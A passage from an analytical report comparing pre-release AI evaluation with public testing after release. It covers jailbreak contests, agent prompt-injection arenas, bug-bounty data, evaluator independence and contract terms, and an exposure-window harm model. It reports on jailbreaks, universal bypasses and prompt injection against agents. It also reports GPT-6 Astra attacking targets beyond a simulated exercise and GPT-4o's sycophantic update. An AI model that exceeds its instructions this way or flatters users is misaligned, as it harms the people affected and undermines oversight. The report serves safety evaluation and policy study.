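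*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first challenge, for which Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 took an active part. The paper estimates that they worked 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range. Participants sent in 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only version of the model gave. When graders required similar detail, the best participant answered six of the ten across all of their reports.

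*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of that work, also covers the second challenge, a public demo that anyone could try for a week in February 2025. The demo had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal bypass and another had a borderline case.

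| | Invited programme | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats |
| Safeguards | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Classifiers for chemical weapons, apparently of a later design that refused far less |
| Task | Ten questions on several kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
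| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after the first result | Automatic grading during the attempt |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in all | $10,000 and $20,000, announced on the third day; $55,000 paid in all |
| Universal bypasses | None | One, plus one borderline case |

A single universal bypass in the demo is weak evidence that the public did better than the invited testers. The demo accounted for 3,700 of the 8,420 hours, so if both groups were equally likely to find a bypass in any given hour, there was a 44% chance that a single one would turn up there. The four people who passed every level are stronger evidence. On the same assumption, and if their successes were independent, the chance that all four would occur in the demo was only about 4%, or between 1% and 8% across the estimated range of invited hours. Something probably did make the demo easier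 to beat, but there are several possible causes in the table besides the people. The invited testers faced a filter that refused nearly half of all ordinary requests, and such a filter is hard to get past. Anthropic also said that the automatic grading in the demo helped attackers.

The difference in speed is clearer. In one week, the public put in almost four-fifths as many hours as the invited group did in two months. This speed may matter more to a developer with a launch date than a difference in skill.

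Anthropic opened the demo to anyone before using the classifiers in its ordinary products, and one stated purpose was to improve them first. The demo therefore shows what a crowd can find, but it doesn't show that a developer has to release something to use one.

After further testing exposed weaknesses in its first generation of classifiers, Anthropic built a second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits red-teamers supported by HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside hackers, as well as UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal bypass in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The lack of a universal bypass is weak evidence that such bypasses had become harder to find. If they were still as easy to find as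 in the demo, at one per 3,700 hours, testers would have had a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

### What large contests on AI agents found

The biggest crowds have tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email, web browsers and code. Gray Swan, a security company that also tests models for developers before release, runs these contests on a public website called the Arena. Participants try to make an agent break its rules in a simulated setting, for instance by leaking a patient's records or making a forbidden payment.

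*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the contest of March and April 2025, which UK AISI and several developers sponsored. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29. Participants made every model violate its policies in every type of scenario. A later contest was smaller but had a stricter standard for success, since the agent had to do the harm and leave no sign of it in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these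 rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. This is only limited evidence that larger crowds find more weaknesses, because participants could reuse an approach that worked. Dziemian and colleagues searched for attacks that were nearly identical in wording and worked in at least three scenarios, and found five families of them. The largest contained 63 attacks and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Each of the first four families came entirely from a different person. The many thousands of successes may therefore reflect a much smaller number of underlying weaknesses, and a handful of people found some of the most general ones.

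Prize money was also concentrated. Gray Swan paid cash prizes to 161 people in the 2025 contest, about 8% of participants. A crowd seems to work partly by finding talented people a company wouldn't have known to hire. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Even a large crowd can make too few attempts at each scenario to reliably find rare flaws. Participants made about 12,000 attempts to break Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 320 per scenario. With that many attempts, a flaw that showed up once in 1,000 tries at a given scenario would have had only a 27% chance of appearing. Participants broke the model in 13 scenarios. The other 24 may be safe, or they may have had too few attempts to reveal a flaw.

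The supply of suitable people may also be shrinking. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack frontier models, because agents are harder to set up and to fool than chatbots were. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep them interested. The Arena's autumn 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $171,800 in spring 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, calls the 2026 contest the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

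Like Anthropic's demo, these contests are not purely testing after release, since the 2025 contest included several models that their developers had not yet released. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Arena, describes testing pre-release models as a regular part of the Arena's work. But the public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. Kahn reports that when a developer wants a crowd to attack an unguarded model, Gray Swan uses private arenas and vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

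The contests also give some evidence that the two stages of testing help each other. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been included, and 16% worked. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other contest models, while attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely succeeded on strong ones. A contracted evaluator with a few days before a launch can therefore start with attacks that a crowd spent weeks collecting. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models and gives UK AISI and CAISI the full set.

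### What a crowd reports when the task is open

Contest organisers choose the goals, so contests can't show which flaws people would look for on their own. An event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 comes closer to showing this. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A flaw was any behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation, and participants had to supply evidence. They submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside.

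Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant. The most common problem was that the participant had shown another example of a well-known failure. A single bad answer proves little about a model whose answers vary, so the reviewers wanted proof that the failure was systematic. They added a lower tier of $50 for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants then sent so many single bypasses that at the end of the first day the reviewers stopped paying for them.

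Most participants had chosen the same task, getting past the model's safeguards, though nobody had told them to. This is evidence that a large group doesn't automatically try a wide range of approaches. McGregor and colleagues suspect they could judge all the reports partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. They expect that assessing reports from a more varied public would take more kinds of expertise.

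The prize for the best single submission went to somebody who had given up on finding bypasses. In an account published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the winner describes noticing that the documentation did not mention legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily and summarised laws that did not exist. Finding this problem required no technical attack, only the idea of checking whether the model suited a particular job. The winner's first version had eight examples, and the winner added 12 after the reviewers asked for 20. The organisers then changed the documentation to warn against using the model for legal advice.

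While working through the reports, the reviewers discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they intended. This discovery needed both groups, because participants could see that the safeguards were failing but couldn't see how the parts fitted together. The event had no hired team working on the same task, so it can't show whether ten paid specialists would have found more in two days. It does show that much of the work of crowd testing falls on the people who read the reports. Several participants produced good reports only after repeated conversations with the reviewers, which a company could hardly offer to millions of users.

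### How long specialists need

UK AISI records how much work its own specialists need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of malicious request, this work differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team took about six hours to break the safeguards of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT, which then gave hacking advice it should have refused.

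Six hours is far less than the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's demo. The two figures concern different models, safeguards and subjects, and UK AISI may have had access that the public lacks, so their ratio is meaningless. But they show why hours are a poor unit for comparing groups. UK AISI's team does this work all the time and has built its own software to send a model thousands of automated prompts, so an hour of its work may be worth many hours of a newcomer's.

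At six hours per bypass, even the three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 would be enough to find one and report it, but not to find most of the others or to attack the repaired version.

How long a jailbreak takes depends heavily on the target. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, gives times for the latest models ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the developer. The time also varies within a single model, because companies put most effort into blocking a few kinds of dangerous request. This explains why users often post toxic answers soon after the release of a model that looked robust in the developer's published tests. Both results may be right, since the specialists and the users are testing different safeguards.

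For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attacked four frontier models under identical conditions and measured what a reliable bypass would cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The study varied the models and not the testers, but the same procedure with one model and two groups of testers would come close to the fair trial of crowds and hired testers that is missing.

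Specialists can also find things that even a skilled tester couldn't find in a public product. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of the model before its release, with the hacking filters off. During an ordinary security exercise in a simulated environment, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its instructions and attacked targets outside the exercise, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. With the filters on, a public tester would have had trouble telling whether the model wasn't attempting such attacks or the filters were stopping them.

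### What bug bounties show about ordinary software

Software companies have been paying strangers to report security flaws for much longer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. The flaws reported this way made up roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities that each company fixed and announced. Each programme cost about as much as one salaried security specialist and found far more flaws than one person could be expected to find.

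This is good evidence that bounties are cheap, but it doesn't show that they can replace staff. About three-quarters of the fixed vulnerabilities were found in other ways, including through the companies' own work. The outsiders were also searching code that employees had already debugged, and most of the code for both browsers was public, unlike the code for a hosted AI model.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, looked at what each additional person contributes. They studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that the number of bugs B grew with the number of researchers h as

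B ∝ h^1.10

so that twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs. Each individual, however, soon ran dry. The frequency of a researcher's kth find in the same programme fell as k^−1.85, which makes a tenth find about 1.4% as common as a first. Rewards rose for later finds, but not fast enough to compensate, and researchers did better by moving to another programme.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person soon finds what their particular skills and habits can reveal. They therefore advise companies to prioritise recruiting new people over keeping those who have already done well, and they describe researchers as complements, not substitutes. If that carries over to AI, a developer that hires the same few evaluators for every model will get less from them than from a changing group. However, the exponent of 1.10 may overstate the effect of adding researchers. Programmes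 with more bugs or better-known companies behind them attract more researchers, so some of the additional finds may be due to the target rather than the size of the crowd.

Attention also fades after launch. Across the 35 programmes, discoveries fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the tenth week brought about 40% as many as the first. Existing programmes also received fewer reports when new ones opened. Frontier models compete for attention in the same way, and developers replace them within months. Assuming that the public makes serious attempts at a steady rate for 300 days therefore overestimates the number made later in that period. The early surge is a point in favour of relying on the public, because scrutiny is greatest in the first weeks, when any harm from a new flaw is just beginning.

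### Flaws that reached the public, and flaws that did not

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to a first group of users. Within ten days *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot professed love and urged him to leave his wife. Bartolo, Carlon and Giansiracusa cite this in *We need a better way to find AI’s dangerous flaws* (Fast Company Middle East) as a failure that Microsoft's internal red teams missed before release. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

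The second case fits less well with the view that early testers simply see too little. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

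Neither failure was so rare that finding it required a huge number of users. A tendency to flatter shows up in a large share of conversations, so someone looking for it would need only a few hundred to find it. In the GPT-4o case, the public helped because its complaints were too loud to ignore, whereas a few uneasy testers had been easy to overrule. Those testers worked for OpenAI, so the case is evidence of how developers treat warnings before release, but little evidence of how well outside evaluators find flaws.

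Good examples of flaws that outsiders found before release and the developer fixed in time are harder to find. The closest well-documented one comes from Anthropic's invited programme. One report seemed at first to contain a universal bypass, but Anthropic found that the classifiers had worked and an error in the software around them had let some text through. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should examine the whole system, not just the filter. They do not say when Anthropic corrected the error, but the participants had found it in a prototype that the company had never used for its ordinary traffic. The universal bypass from the public demo is a similar case, because Anthropic learned of it before putting the classifiers into production.

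The shortage of such examples is weak evidence of how often early testing works. When Bing misbehaved, a newspaper published the transcript. But when a contracted evaluator reports a flaw under a duty of confidentiality and the developer fixes it before launch, the public may see nothing. Anyone who compares the two stages by their famous cases will therefore underrate testing before release.

### Which flaws each group finds better

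The public is best at finding failures that ordinary users can recognise and that testers did not think to look for, such as sycophancy, an alarming turn in a long conversation, or confident advice about imaginary laws. Open contests also produce unusual ways to bypass safeguards, found by people whom nobody would have hired, and large collections of examples that later testers can reuse. A larger and more varied group does seem to help with these kinds of flaw, though a small minority of its members finds many of them.

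Specialists have the advantage when safeguards are strong, when someone must judge whether an answer is dangerous, and when the evidence is visible only with the filters off. They also deliver findings in a form that a developer can use within a few days. But they mostly find what they set out to find, a weakness that a larger or more frequently changing group of contracted evaluators could reduce.

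There is stronger evidence that crowds are useful than that it is useful to wait until release to consult them. In both Anthropic's demo and the Arena, hundreds of outsiders tested systems that were not yet in general use. A developer can have a crowd test a hosted model's safeguards before release at moderate cost, since the demo's prizes totaled $55,000. It can't open a helpful-only version to a crowd, because it would have to restrict that version to a small vetted group, and it can't observe before release the habits that people form over months of ordinary use.

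## Independence of testers before and after release

A second argument for testing after release is that the testers can be more independent. An unaffiliated tester needs no invitation, signs no confidentiality agreement and can publish without approval. Readers may therefore have more reason to trust that tester's findings than those of a contracted team that had much more access but needed permission to report what it found.

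This argument matters more for some purposes of testing than for others. If the aim is to get flaws fixed, publication hardly matters, because a contracted evaluator will report them to the developer anyway. Independence matters more when the aim is to check a developer's claims, inform the public, or give the developer a reason to take care for fear of an embarrassing report.

### The parts of independence

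Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence. That influence can come from the developer, or from whoever supplies the computing power, model access and money. Their framework leads to four parts on which to compare testers:

- Choice of what to test: whether the tester picks the model, the questions and the methods.
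- Funding: whether the tester's income depends on the developer.
- Editorial control: whether the tester decides what to publish and when.
- Freedom from retaliation: whether the tester can report bad news without losing access, future work or a lawsuit.

A simple calculation shows how independence trades off against depth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw. If the flaw exists, a tester finds it with probability d, and a finding reaches the public with probability r. If readers know that the test took place and no report of the flaw appears, the chance that the model has it anyway is

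(1 − dr) / (2 − dr)

How much the public can learn from a tester's silence depends only on the product dr, the chance that the tester would find a flaw and publish it. Suppose a contracted evaluator would find the flaw 80% of the time but could publish only half of such findings, while an unaffiliated tester would find it 40% of the time and always publish. For both, dr is 0.4, and silence from either one alone would lower the public's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to 37.5%. In this invented example, the public learns as much from shallow testing as from deep testing that a developer partly censors.

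### What the contracts allow

In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers of unreleased models may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the unreleased models, their outputs, the work that evaluators produce with them, and the terms of the agreement.

A model stops counting as non-public once OpenAI releases it, but the definition of "non-public" also covers versions and snapshots. Results from a helpful-only version or an unreleased checkpoint therefore stay confidential after launch, and often nobody else can obtain them. Another excerpt exempts academic publications about the public version and ends the duty of confidentiality, except for trade secrets, after two years.

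OpenAI described the same division in the survey that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. The institute's record of publication terms shows how much they varied between companies:

| Developer | Terms |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prior approval for work from the pre-release period; no approval for independent tests of the deployed model |
| Anthropic | Publication after company review and possible redaction |
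| xAI | Publication after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Publication without approval once the model is out |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluators chose their methods; company staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports |

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. OpenAI then set out its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix the problems assessors find before publication and could request redactions.

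Delaying a report to allow time for repairs makes sense when the report would teach attackers a working method. There is less reason to delay a finding that a developer's safety argument is weak, since readers can't misuse it. Without a fixed limit on the delay, a developer could also hold back a report until a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer would carry its secrets to another. Another person said that what developers treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For instance, OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether its training methods reward deception.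 If a method did, its details might be both a trade secret and the main evidence of danger.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo Research announced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

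That last right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing won't mistake its absence for a clean result. METR had a similar right when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A contracted evaluator can therefore publish a conclusion that the developer may not welcome.

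A report can still leave some redactions undisclosed. METR acknowledged that redactions removed a number of interesting details supporting the key claims of its *Frontier Risk Report*, and that the text does not note each removal.

### Dependence on goodwill

Even an evaluator with a good contract has to consider whether it will get another. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought the same problem led to short testing windows and limited connections to the models.

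According to METR's account of its *Frontier Risk Report*, it sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval, so METR made the final decisions about the text at that stage. But METR also wrote that its need for strong working relationships had shaped the whole exercise. It let companies leave the pilot silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies didn't have to threaten anything to have this influence, because an evaluator that hopes to examine a developer's future models has a lot to lose from a dispute over one paragraph.

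Personal ties can have a similar effect. Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. These ties give METR a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that it has been. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that it can resist the pressure.

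Funding threatens METR's independence less than that of most evaluators. METR relies on donations, accepts no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies.

Other evaluators take payment from developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says it never ties payment to results. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

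Even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its findings, those findings can affect whether the developer hires it again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that understated the risk of subprime mortgages. The comparison is imperfect, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and a developer that switched evaluators might attract notice. But developers choose their evaluators, just as banks chose their rating agencies, and that choice made leniency profitable for the agencies.

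### What unaffiliated testers depend on

An unaffiliated tester of a hosted model also depends on the developer. The developer can close the tester's account, sets its usage limits, and may forbid attempts to get around safeguards in its terms of service. A serious test of those safeguards looks much like an attack, so the monitoring that catches criminals can also catch researchers. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

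A study of twelve African evaluation projects by Adan and colleagues suggests that testers' independence depends heavily on control over the means of testing. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Someone who writes excellent tests for a hosted model but runs them through an ordinary account is in much the same position.

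One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspensions. The technical one matters because a company can suspend an account with almost no effort or expense, and doing so can end a study halfway through.

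Developers can't easily tell who is acting in good faith, since an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. A developer could ask researchers to register first, but researchers would then need something close to an invitation. An outside body, such as a university, could vet them instead. Developers could also judge people by their conduct, such as whether they reported a flaw promptly and kept dangerous outputs private, but an automated filter can't easily apply that test while the research is under way.

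Developers now offer only part of this. Prize contests such as Anthropic's public demo invite attacks, but the organiser chooses the targets. Some developers give researchers free credits, which reduce the cost of testing but leave the developer in control of access. OpenAI's reported terms let people publish independent tests of a deployed model without approval, but this permission doesn't guarantee that the account will stay open long enough to finish the work.

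These problems mostly disappear with an open-weight model. Once testers have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't revoke their access, limit their queries or see what they ask.

Unaffiliated testers can also have commercial interests, like the security companies that attacked GPT-5 in its first week. Such interests make false alarms more likely, and the calculation above doesn't account for them. But anyone with an account can repeat a test of a public product, at least until the developer changes it, so other researchers can expose an exaggerated claim. They can't do that for a result from a private checkpoint. Testing after release is therefore credible partly because others can check it, whatever the first tester's motives.

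The ratings below are rough judgements from these terms and cases.

| Part of independence | Contracted evaluator | Unaffiliated tester, hosted model | Unaffiliated tester, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to test | Partial: often free to choose methods, within the access granted | Partial: any question, but only about the public product | Strong |
| Funding | Weak if the developer pays; strong if donors or governments do | Usually strong, though some testers sell security products | Usually strong, with the same exception |
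| Editorial control | Weak to partial: review, redaction and sometimes approval | Strong | Strong |
| Freedom from retaliation | Weak: the developer need not invite the evaluator again | Partial: the developer can close the account | Strong |

The clearest advantage unaffiliated testers have over contracted evaluators is control over what they publish. They are also less vulnerable to retaliation, though this advantage is smaller when the model is hosted. A tester who loses access to a hosted model can often open another account or ask a colleague to repeat the test, while a contracted evaluator has no other way to reach an unreleased model.

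### Evidence that no amount of independence supplies

If the public product gives no sign of a flaw, d is zero for an unaffiliated tester, and so is dr. The tester's silence then leaves the chance of a flaw at 50%, no matter how free the tester is to publish.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic illustrates why testers need access to information as well as independence. To judge whether the models had crossed the warning threshold, METR read a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data. Unaffiliated testers could have published any opinion about the threshold, but they would have had little to base it on.

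The same objection applies to contracted evaluators when the developer selects what they see. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of such work as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They propose that evaluators write down in advance which evidence they need, and that a finding of insufficient evidence count as a valid result. A developer could not then improve its result by withholding documents.

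### Making early access independent

Defenders of pre-release access can reply that its lack of independence comes from the terms of access, which can change. Deep access is much more useful to the public when evaluators can report what they find. In the earlier example, a contracted evaluator found the flaw 80% of the time but could publish only half of such findings. If better terms let the evaluator publish 90% of them, the chance of a flaw when the evaluator reported nothing would fall to about 22%, compared with 37.5% for the unaffiliated tester.

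The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out five minimum conditions for such terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant commercial business with the developers and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also ask developers to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Redactions should be time-limited and made only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

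The signatories also want evaluators to be protected against retaliation, including lawsuits, and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's November agreements meet some of these conditions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, and METR sets its own priorities within the training run it examines. But the rule on employee conversations restricts what Apollo can publish, and Mowshowitz argues that the access falls short of the employee level that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Another of the four, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. He also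 cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The letter leaves two problems unsolved. Its exception for intellectual property covers the material that, according to Reuters, causes disputes over redaction. And a promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce against a developer that chooses a different evaluator next time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes the second criticism of AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, which the letter gives as an example of suitable terms. He adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, the company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary in the middle of the evaluation. A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed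 would deal with that case, but evaluators would still want to be invited back.

Government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI avoid the commercial threat to independence because they don't need developers' fees. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits work with both institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. But public funding doesn't guarantee access. UK AISI had no testing window before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1, and the European Commission failed to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. Governments may also have reasons to protect a domestic company or keep a discovery secret. A government institute can make up for some of a private evaluator's weaknesses, but it still needs the developer's permission to test a model unless the law gives it a right of access.

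Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help to govern would select, assign and pay the evaluators. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could reward a lenient evaluator with repeat business. American law already uses compulsory fees to fund the body that oversees company auditors.

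A voluntary fund would be weaker. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust it cannot revoke, but the board still relies on the company to refill it.

A fund solves the problem of payment, and the proposal deals with access separately. If a developer refused to hand over evidence, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto. Together, these rules would remove much of the reason for evaluators to please developers, but they need legislation. Illinois has enacted part of the idea in a law that, from 2028, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors, though the law doesn't specify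 an authority to decide which auditors qualify.

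## Harm that occurs before a flaw is found

However large and independent the public is, it can't test a model it does not yet have. The objection that follows from this runs in four steps:

1. Testing after release begins at the same moment as the public's exposure to the model's flaws.
2. Finding a flaw takes time, and so does fixing it.
3. Some people come to harm in that time.
4. Nobody can repair some of that harm afterwards.

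If all four are true, even the best testing after release will fail to prevent some harm. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about launch decisions, arguing that evaluators who get no access before release can't warn of a dangerous capability in time, so the developer may launch a model it would otherwise have held back. The first step is true almost by definition, though a developer can weaken it by opening access gradually or by letting the public attack a system that is not yet in use, as Anthropic did with its classifier demo. How much the other three matter depends on the flaw.

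### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a model's release and the point at which somebody has found a flaw in it and the developer has fixed it. If the flaw does harm at a steady rate, the expected harm is

H = r × s × (t₁ + t₂)

where r is the number of harmful events a day, s is the severity of each event, t₁ is the number of days it takes to find the flaw and t₂ the number of days it takes to fix it.

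In a hypothetical example, users take 100 days to find each of two flaws, which was the average wait for a first report of the one-in-10-million flaw in the earlier example. The developer takes 3 more days to repair each flaw, so the window is 103 days.

The common flaw does 1 unit of harm ten times a day, perhaps by giving people bad advice that costs them a little money. Over the 103-day window, it does 10 × 1 × 103 = 1,030 units of harm.

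The catastrophic flaw has a 0.1% chance each day of leading to a single event that costs a million units, such as a successful attack on a hospital network. The chance that this happens within the window is 1 − 0.999¹⁰³, or 9.8%, and the expected harm is about 98,000 units. (The formula above gives 103,000, because it allows the event to happen more than once.)

| Days to find the flaw | Window | Harm from the common flaw | Chance of the catastrophe | Expected harm from the catastrophic flaw |
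|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 days | 1,030 | 9.8% | 98,000 |
| 10 | 13 days | 130 | 1.3% | 12,900 |
| 1 | 4 days | 40 | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 0 | 3 days | 30 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

Finding the flaws in one day instead of 100 cuts the harm from each by about 96%. That is nearly enough for the common flaw, since the developer could compensate the few people affected. But the catastrophic flaw still causes 4,000 units of harm, almost four times what the common flaw causes when it stays open for the whole 103 days. Even instant discovery would leave 3,000 units, because the repair takes three days.

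The catastrophic flaw is also less likely to be found quickly. By day 100, the common flaw has caused a thousand small incidents, any of which could have prompted a complaint. The catastrophic flaw has most likely caused none, and because its first incident is the disaster, someone has to find it beforehand by deliberately looking for it.

Suppose a contracted evaluator has a 30% chance of finding the catastrophic flaw before launch, in time to fix it. The value of pre-release access, W(a), is then about 29,000 units if the public would take 100 days to find the flaw, 1,200 if it would take one day, and 900 if it would find the flaw at once. So W(a) falls steeply as public testing gets faster, but it never reaches zero.

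This comparison depends heavily on the invented 0.1% daily chance of catastrophe. If the chance were one in a million, the expected harm over 103 days would be only about 103 units, and the common flaw would be the bigger worry. Nobody can measure such chances well for frontier models, and people who disagree about this objection often do so because they estimate the chance differently.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

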